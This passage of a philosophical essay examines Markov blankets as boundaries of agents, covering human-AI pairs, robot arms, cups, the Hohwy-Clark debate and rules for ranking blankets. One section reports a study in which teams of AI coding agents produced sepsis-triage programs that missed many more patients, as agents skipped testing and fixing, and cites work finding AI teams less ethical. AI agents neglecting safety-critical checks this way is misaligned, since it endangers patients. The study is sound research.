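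They expect these boundaries to move. When people hand part of a task to an intelligent tool, they "pull in" their blanket, because they stop controlling some things and stop watching others. If our shopkeeper stops looking at the loading bay, for example, the shopkeeper loses a sensory state, and so does the pair.

Murray-Smith and colleagues propose inferring the blankets statistically from interaction data and tracking how they change with the tool and the situation. This could show when a user is losing control to a tool. Their paper is purely theoretical, and they warn that small groups of users may not provide enough data.

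The delivery example shows roughly how much data they would need. A standard statistical test would need about 170 recorded deliveries to reliably detect the leak of 0.041 bits, and about 3,000 to detect the colleague's leak of 0.003 bits. The records would also have to include whether each delivery had really arrived. Ordinary interaction logs mostly contain what passed between the person and the computer, but testing for a blanket around the pair also requires measurements of what is inside and outside it.

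So far, applied work has concentrated on simulating users. *An Active Inference Model of Mouse Point-and-Click Behaviour* (2025) simulates someone moving a cursor to a target and clicking on it. *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm* (Paterson, Stein and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who wants a robot arm to touch two particular objects out of four. The user sees a preview of a possible movement and can answer only that they are satisfied or dissatisfied. One program uses these answers to estimate which objects the user wants the arm to touch, and another uses the estimates to move the arm. The arm succeeded less often than when the second program was given the targets. In this system, the designers know what passes between the user and the two programs because they specified it.

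Engineers can also choose a different boundary if it suits the task. In *Environment-Centric Active Inference*, Esaki, Matsumura and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers usually decide for themselves what counts as the agent, and choose the robot out of habit. They tried a model with no agent, in which two robot arms and the object they had to move were all part of the environment. When the target was beyond the first arm's reach, a conventional model built around that arm found no consistent plan. In the new model, the first arm put the object down between the two arms, and the second carried it to the target.

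The wider model worked better because it included the second arm and places that the first couldn't reach. Esaki and colleagues use "Markov blanket" to mean the set of variables in a model, and they didn't test whether those variables screened anything off. The experiment therefore supports modelling both arms, but it provides little evidence about whether the two arms form one agent.

### Cups and their users

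Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, applies blankets to product design. The surface of a cup is a blanket between its contents and the outside world, including the user's hand. Possati adapts Beck and Ramstead's algorithm to use the cup's purpose as well as the physical data, and to penalise boundaries that don't meet the designer's requirements.

In one simulation, a cup consisted of 30 points, and the data only weakly favoured one boundary over another. Using the same data, the algorithm put ten points in the boundary when given the requirements for an espresso cup and eight when given those for a travel mug. This is useful to a designer, who wants a surface that does its job. But if researchers used this method on weak data about a person and an AI assistant, the boundary they found could partly reflect what they wanted the pair to do.

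Possati also claims that a cup's blanket and its user's blanket are "ontologically different kinds of boundary". The cup is inert. The user's hand has sensory states, such as the temperature of the skin, and active states, such as the strength of the grip, and the user adjusts the grip to avoid surprises. This is a real difference in how the things inside the blankets respond, but it is hard to see it as a difference between the blankets themselves, because Possati gives a single definition of a blanket and both satisfy it.

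On the broader readings of the free energy principle, even the cup minimises surprise, as a pebble does. An AI assistant is more like the user than the cup is in one respect, since its harness has both sensory and active states, but this doesn't settle whether the assistant and the user form a single system.

### Teams that behave unlike their members

A pair or a team could seem like an agent because it behaves differently from any of its members. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to a single AI agent and to a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders that all ran the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points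 lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's.

The gap varied a lot, and on a news recommendation task the same model's team did almost as well as the single agent. In the sepsis task, diffusion of responsibility explained most of the difference. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and give the whole team a written safety specification. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, had already found that teams can behave less ethically than single models.

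None of this shows that a team has a Markov blanket. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't look for one, and their explanation depends on how the agents divided the work. Putting one agent in charge of safety changed what the team did, but the team still received the same task and produced the same kind of program, so a boundary around it would not have moved.

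## Does anything rank one blanket above the others?

A model run, a harness, a person and a human-AI pair can each have a Markov blanket. To say which of them is the agent, we need a rule that ranks one blanket above the rest. Philosophers have argued over a similar choice, between a man alone and the man with his notebook, and some of the rules tested below come from that dispute.

### Hohwy's boundary around the brain

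The philosopher Jakob Hohwy assumes that everything the brain does serves to reduce prediction error, the gap between the sensory input it predicts and the input it receives. He argues in *The self-evidencing brain* (2016) that if this is right, the mind ends roughly where the nervous system does.

Suppose you see a footprint in the snow outside your window and conclude that a burglar left it. The burglar explains the footprint, and the footprint is your evidence for the burglar. This is reasonable, but if someone suggests that hoaxers made the footprint, your belief in the burglar can't rule that out. You would need separate evidence. Hohwy thinks the brain is in this position about everything beyond its senses, because all its evidence arrives through them. The senses therefore form an "evidentiary boundary", and the brain can only infer what lies on the other side. Hohwy's 2017 chapter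 *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* describes this boundary as a Markov blanket and equates the agent with the model inside it.

On the input side, the boundary lies at the sensory receptors, including those that report on muscles and internal organs. On the output side, it lies mainly in the spinal cord, where the brain's predictions about the limbs meet signals from the muscles. On this theory, we move by predicting that we are moving, and reflexes make the prediction come true. This boundary places the heart and the hands in the world outside the mind.

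Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a mind can include objects. In their example, Otto, who has mild Alzheimer's disease, looks up a museum's address in a notebook, while Inga remembers it. They argued that if the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, it is part of his mind.

Hohwy makes three objections to counting the notebook as part of Otto's mind. First, the notebook doesn't seem to exchange predictions and errors with the brain as levels of the brain do with one another. Second, it may help to reduce error for a while, as a gun does for someone facing a tiger, but the system that keeps error low over the long run is most likely the ordinary organism. Third, Otto's brain already models the notebook as something outside the brain, so counting it as part of his mind puts it outside one boundary and inside another. That would create two overlapping agents, Otto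 and Otto-with-notebook.

Hohwy treats the notebook as a source that Otto trusts unusually strongly. Otto expects to see its pages on the way to the museum, whereas Inga's memory only shapes what she expects to see and isn't something she expects to see itself.

The objection about multiplying agents also applies inside the skull. Hohwy describes the cortex as a hierarchy in which each level predicts the activity of the one below. If we leave out the lowest level, the remaining levels still have a boundary and model what lies beyond it, which now includes the lowest level. We can then leave out the next level, and so on. Hohwy admits that each of us would contain many of these "shrinked" agents.

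Hohwy's preferred solution is to rank agents by how well they minimise prediction error in the long run. The highest-ranked agent is the system "best at revisiting a limited (but not too small) set of states". Hohwy thinks this is the nervous system, because agents with narrower boundaries can't visit enough states and those with wider boundaries don't stay orderly for long. Hohwy judges this plausible but hasn't measured it, and accepts that giving this boundary priority will need further argument.

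### Clark's web and caterpillar

Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, replies that a part can belong to a predicting system without making predictions. He imagines aliens whose brains store some memories as fixed images, which they must reinterpret each time they recall them. We would still count these images as part of the aliens' minds, although they are as inert as Otto's notebook. Similarly, the stones that some birds swallow grind food in the gut and help a larger system survive without doing much themselves.

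In the long run, an address in a notebook can help someone keep a job, and so keep eating. Clark compares the notebook to a spider's web, which is outside the spider's body but belongs to the system that keeps the spider alive. He calls the boundary around a person and a notebook defensible but "non-unique", because there is also a smaller system to which the notebook is external.

Clark's hardest case for Hohwy is the caterpillar. Turning into a butterfly is part of how the insect survives, and it depends on genes that biologists can block to stop the caterpillar from becoming a pupa. But if the caterpillar's expected states are crawling, eating leaves and not mating, the change looks like a disastrous failure to stay in them. No single blanket lasts from one form to the other. Clark concludes that the self-evidencing system is the whole life cycle, and that an agent is a process that keeps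 rebuilding its boundary.

People change their boundaries too, by learning to use tools. Suppose a surgeon replaces the lens in your eye with one that also detects infrared light. It would be odd to say that your senses still end where the old lens did. Clark then imagines you getting the same information from glasses. If the implanted lens can move the boundary, it is hard to see why glasses that you use just as fluently can't.

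Clark concludes that "no blanket or set of blankets is privileged in and of itself", and that we choose which to emphasise according to what we want to explain. Clark has the better case on the number of agents, because Hohwy calls the extra agents unattractive rather than impossible, and has to accept the shrunken ones anyway. The caterpillar example is less decisive. It shows that the long-run rule can't select one fixed blanket, but Hohwy could apply the rule to whole life cycles instead. Both of them would then need to know which stages belong to the same life before looking for its blankets, and they couldn't learn that from a blanket.

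### One rule, two answers

Michael Kirchhoff and Julian Kiverstein accept the long-run rule but reject the boundary that Hohwy draws with it. In *The Markov Blanketed Mind*, a post on The Brains Blog, they argue that an animal's prediction error depends on what kind of body it has and where it lives, so the blanket belongs around the whole embodied agent. The blanket can also grow beyond the body. A spider maintains its web, which extends its sensory surface. Otto keeps his notebook up to date, and without it he would often find himself in situations he didn't expect. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein therefore place the web and the notebook inside the blanket and call the mind's boundary "negotiable".

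Facchin points out in *Extended predictive minds* that the two sides apply the same rule and reach opposite conclusions. At least one side must have misapplied it, so thinking in terms of blankets hasn't made the mind's boundary easier to find.

Facchin also argues that using blankets to settle where the mind ends is circular. If a blanket is by definition the boundary of an organism, then using it as the boundary of the mind assumes the disputed claim that the mind stops at the organism. If blankets occur at every scale, we need some other criterion to pick one, and that criterion settles the question. Either way, we have to specify the system before we can find its blanket, as Pearl's rule requires.

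Facchin also argues that the long-run rule includes the wrong things. Clothes keep our temperature close to what the body expects, and we wear them most of the time. Perhaps no particular garment qualifies, because we change clothes, but an indestructible suit worn for life would. So would the liver, which also helps to regulate temperature and which nearly everyone keeps for life. Neither the suit nor the liver processes information, so neither seems to be part of anyone's mind.

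The rule also leaves out things that belong. Suppose surgeons remove part of a child's brain after an injury, and the child then lives a long life. The tissue was surely part of the child's mind before the operation, but it played no role in keeping error low for most of that life. The same is true of the many connections between brain cells that everyone loses while growing up.

These examples count more strongly against the rule as a guide to where a mind ends than as a guide to where an agent ends, because it isn't strange to call a person's liver part of the agent. The removed tissue is a problem on both readings, since it was part of the child as well as the child's mind.

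Facchin's last objection is that defining "internal" as "inside the mind's Markov blanket" makes internalism true by definition. Internalists say that the mind is entirely internal, and externalists such as Clark deny it. Under this definition, everything in the mind is internal, including Otto's notebook if it is part of his mind. Facchin quotes Hohwy as noticing that this makes Clark an internalist. But Clark and Hohwy would still disagree about the notebook, so the definition doesn't settle their dispute.

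### Minimality and long-run surprisal

The mildest rule is to prefer a Markov boundary to a padded blanket. Every inside has its own Markov boundary, so all 70 insides in the thermometer chain still tie. A stricter rule would prefer the boundary with the fewest variables. Ten insides would still tie, because each of thermometers 2 to 6 can be a one-variable boundary, with either the readings to its left or the readings to its right as the inside. The number of boundary variables is also an odd criterion for picking out an agent, since this rule would rank a jar with one pinhole above an animal with eyes, ears and skin.

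The long-run rule adds something that the definition of a blanket lacks, an average over time. Hohwy and his opponents haven't calculated it for the systems they compare, and a calculation would face a problem with units. For $k$ Gaussian variables with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the average surprisal is

$$\tfrac12 \ln\big[(2\pi e)^k \det \Sigma\big].$$

In the thermometer chain, the boundary of {1} is {2} and the boundary of {3} is {2, 4}. The table gives the average surprisal of each boundary for two choices of temperature unit.

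| Unit of temperature | Surprisal of {2} | Surprisal of {2, 4} | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 1.42 | 2.57 | {1} |
| Ten standard deviations | −0.88 | −2.03 | {3} |

Changing the unit of temperature changes which boundary ranks first, even though the rod is the same. The surprisal of a continuous reading depends on its probability per unit of temperature, so a change of unit shifts the surprisal of a boundary with two variables by twice as much as that of a boundary with one.

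We can avoid this by rounding every reading to a fixed step, such as a tenth of a degree. Surprisal can then never be negative, and adding a variable can never lower the average. But this version favours small boundaries that vary little. The best possible score is zero, and a boundary that never changes achieves it. Hohwy's phrase "but not too small" is meant to exclude such cases, but it sets no minimum number of states, and the result may depend on that number. Ties also remain among the ten insides with one-variable boundaries, which have equal surprisal because all seven thermometers vary by the same amount.

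### Depth of planning

The distinction between "mere" and "adaptive" active inference suggests planning depth as a way to choose between blankets, though nobody appears to have proposed it. By this criterion, the agent would be whichever system compares possible futures furthest ahead. This adds a model of the future to the definition of a blanket, and it would explain why we rank a person above the person's liver.

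Ranking systems by how far ahead they plan works less well between a group and its members. In the voting group that Waade and colleagues built, the group and its members all plan two plays ahead, so they tie. More generally, if we count members' plans as the group's own, the group's planning horizon is never shorter than theirs, so it always ties with them or ranks above them. If we count only plans that no single member has, the simulated ant colony has none, and an ant ranks above it.

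We would also have to decide how to measure depth, for example in steps or in time. A chess program might look 20 moves ahead in a game that lasts ten minutes, while someone planting an oak may be thinking two steps and 50 years ahead. One person's horizon also changes constantly. Someone may think about retirement over breakfast and later, when a cyclist swerves in front of them, only about the next half-second, but we don't usually think a different agent has taken over.

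### Best statistical fit

We could also choose blankets by looking for the simplest good description of the data, as Beck and Ramstead's detection algorithm does. This adds data, a family of models and a penalty for complexity to the definition of a blanket.

For the thermometer chain, an unconstrained Gaussian model of the seven variables has 28 adjustable numbers in its covariance matrix. Suppose each candidate model imposes one boundary by setting to zero every entry of the precision matrix that links an inside variable to an outside one. With {1} inside and {2} as the boundary, five variables are outside, so the model has 1 × 5 = 5 fewer adjustable numbers. With {1, 2, 3} inside and {4} as the boundary, it has 3 × 3 = 9 fewer, the largest reduction possible. All these models fit the true distribution perfectly, so with enough data the rule selects the one with the fewest adjustable numbers,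 whose boundary is {4}.

That singles out one boundary from the many that pass Pearl's test, but {1, 2, 3} and {5, 6, 7} tie as candidates for the inside. The same problem affects moving systems. Beck and Ramstead point out that a blanket's behaviour describes both how an object responds to its surroundings and how they respond to it.

The result also depends on allowing each model only one boundary. A model that omits every link missing from the chain needs only 13 numbers and fits equally well, so it ranks above the model with {4}. It also contains all 70 boundaries, so the best description of the rod doesn't single one out.

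Beck and Ramstead also want the divisions to largely agree with human intuition. That is a reasonable check on an algorithm that looks for flames and cells, but it helps less when people's intuitions conflict, as they do about Otto.

### Strength of separation

We could instead rank blankets by how fully they separate inside from outside. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025) assigns each point in space a number between 0 and 1, called Markov blanket density, which measures how fully a local blanket makes inside and outside independent. This number replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a blanket exists. It depends on the observer and the scale at which they observe.

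Possati doesn't use density to choose between agents. On this account, agents tend to move towards regions of lower density, where they are more closely coupled to their surroundings. Where the density is 1, Possati says, no inference across the boundary is possible and the free energy principle doesn't apply. Ranking blankets from highest density to lowest would therefore put things that can't be agents first.

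That claim is hard to square with the standard definition of a blanket. Thermometers 1 and 3 are independent given thermometer 2, but they still correlate at 0.64, so reading the first gives a good guess about the third. Two sides of a boundary can be perfectly conditionally independent even when a lot of influence passes through it. Possati's conclusion would make more sense if density measured isolation.

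On the standard definition, every exact blanket has a leak of zero, so all 70 insides in the chain tie again. In systems that do leak, we can often reduce the leak by making the boundary thicker, as in the wall with two layers, so this rule can conflict with minimality. A tight seal is also not a sign of agency, since a closed vacuum flask separates its contents from the kitchen better than a membrane separates a cell from its surroundings.

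### Self-maintenance

Most of the rules so far take the boundary as given and measure something about it. *A Matter of Time* is about what produced it. Much like van Es and Kirchhoff, it calls a system autonomous if the system itself regenerates the parts that control its processes while exchanging matter with its surroundings. A flame and a thermostat can also maintain a stable pattern, but whoever sets the thermostat chooses its target.

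Autonomy is only one of four conditions. The others are goal-directedness (acting to stay viable), agency (anticipating possible futures and adjusting to them) and open-endedness (being able to change what counts as staying viable).

This rule can separate levels that Pearl's rule treats alike. A mature human red blood cell has a membrane and a blanket, but it has no nucleus and can't make new proteins. The body, which replaces the cell, does much better on this test. But most other cells rebuild themselves, as the body does, so the rule can still rank a cell and the body equally.

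*A Matter of Time* compares organisations by which relations between their parts they retain. This gives only a partial order, so two systems can be unranked without being tied. As a simplified example, suppose one system can repair itself and sense its surroundings, while another can repair itself and move. Neither ranks higher, because each has an ability the other lacks. A third system with all three abilities would rank above both. To choose between the first two, someone would have to decide how much moving is worth compared with sensing.

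Of the rules considered here, self-maintenance best explains why biologists prefer the membrane to an arbitrary boundary inside the cell. But it also makes the Markov blanket nearly redundant, because we would identify the boundary entirely by finding out which components produce which others.

### Explanatory purpose

Hohwy and Clark come closest to agreeing on the last rule. Hohwy suggests asking why one thing happened rather than another, and picking the agent that made the difference. Suppose Otto turned left rather than right because of the address in his notebook. Otto together with the notebook is then the system that explains the turn. If we ask why he went to a museum rather than a cinema, the answer may be his love of painting, and the explanation no longer includes the notebook.

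Choosing a blanket by the question we want to answer adds a criterion that isn't in the definition of a blanket, and it leads us to different blankets for different questions. Even a single question can have two good answers. We could explain why the simulated ants found the food again by describing one ant's choices or how the colony's trails fade, and neither explanation rules out the other.

Hohwy warns that we can switch from discussing one agent to discussing another without noticing. Otto-with-notebook may know the address when Otto alone does not, so an argument about "Otto" can go wrong if the name shifts from one to the other partway through.

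Facchin objects that what a mind consists of doesn't depend on anyone's interests. A neuroscientist may study only the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, but that doesn't make the hippocampus the whole mind. A defender can reply that all the boundaries are real and that our interests only determine which one we talk about. This reply is sensible, but it leaves the boundaries unranked, and which one counts as the agent's then depends on the purpose for which someone is asking.

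### A theory that keeps only the maximum

A similar problem arises in integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. Any set of connected brain cells could in principle be conscious, and so could larger and smaller sets that overlap with it, but under the theory only one of these overlapping sets is conscious.

Integrated information theory starts from features it assumes every experience has and works out what a physical system would need to have them. As *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* explains, one requirement is integration. The present state of the whole system must carry more information about its past and future than its parts do separately. To test this, theorists divide the system into parts and replace the signals between them with random noise. The system's integrated information, written $\Phi$, is the amount of information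 lost under the division that loses the least.

Overlapping systems can all have a $\Phi$ score, but under the exclusion postulate only the one with the highest score is conscious. The argument for this is that an experience is definite, with certain contents and no others. In an invented example, part of a person's brain scores 4, the whole brain scores 5 and a group the person belongs to scores 2. Of these, only the whole brain is conscious, though another person's brain can be conscious too because it shares no parts with the first. If the group's score somehow rose to 6, the group would be conscious and its members would not.

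The uniqueness comes from the postulate, not from the calculation. Without exclusion, we could say that the brain region, the brain and the group are all conscious to different degrees. Free-energy theorists could add a similar postulate, for example that among overlapping systems with blankets, only the one with the lowest long-run surprisal is an agent. They would have to argue for it, and the argument from experience doesn't easily carry over to agency. A committee member can act for themselves and take part in the committee's decisions on the same afternoon, and it is not obvious that only one of the two, the member or the committee, can be an agent.

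A postulate that keeps the highest-scoring candidate can't choose between tied ones. In the thermometer chain, the best single boundary left {1, 2, 3} and {5, 6, 7} tied. They don't overlap, so exclusion would keep both. If we count the boundary as part of the agent, they overlap at thermometer 4 but are still tied, so we would need another rule. There is also some doubt about the score itself. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* mentions inconsistencies between the proposed versions of $\Phi$ and questions about whether anyone can calculate it for realistic systems.

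### The rules applied to AI systems

We now apply the seven rules to a single model run, the harness around it, and a pair such as the shopkeeper and the AI assistant, using the blankets worked out earlier. An asterisk marks a verdict that depends on facts someone would have to measure for the particular system, such as how regular a harness's tool results are over several months.

Self-maintenance is the most decisive criterion, and none of the three candidates meets it. The shopkeeper alone does, but that is a different candidate. Explanatory purpose can favour any of the three.

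| Rule | Model run | Harness | Human-AI pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimality | Qualifies, sometimes with two boundaries | Qualifies | Qualifies in a simple model* |
| Lowest long-run surprisal | Too brief to have a long run | Could win* | Could win if the pair lasts* |
| Depth of planning | Depends on the model and the task* | Could go further, using stored plans* | At least as deep as the person's |
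| Best statistical fit | Unknown* | Unknown* | Unknown* |
| Strength of separation | Perfect, but trivially so | Perfect if the record includes every input* | Probably leaks through the rest of the person's life* |
| Self-maintenance | Fails | Fails | Fails, though the person passes |
| Explanatory purpose | Wins for "Why this word?" | Wins for "Why did it reuse last month's note?" | Wins for "Why did the shop order twice?" |
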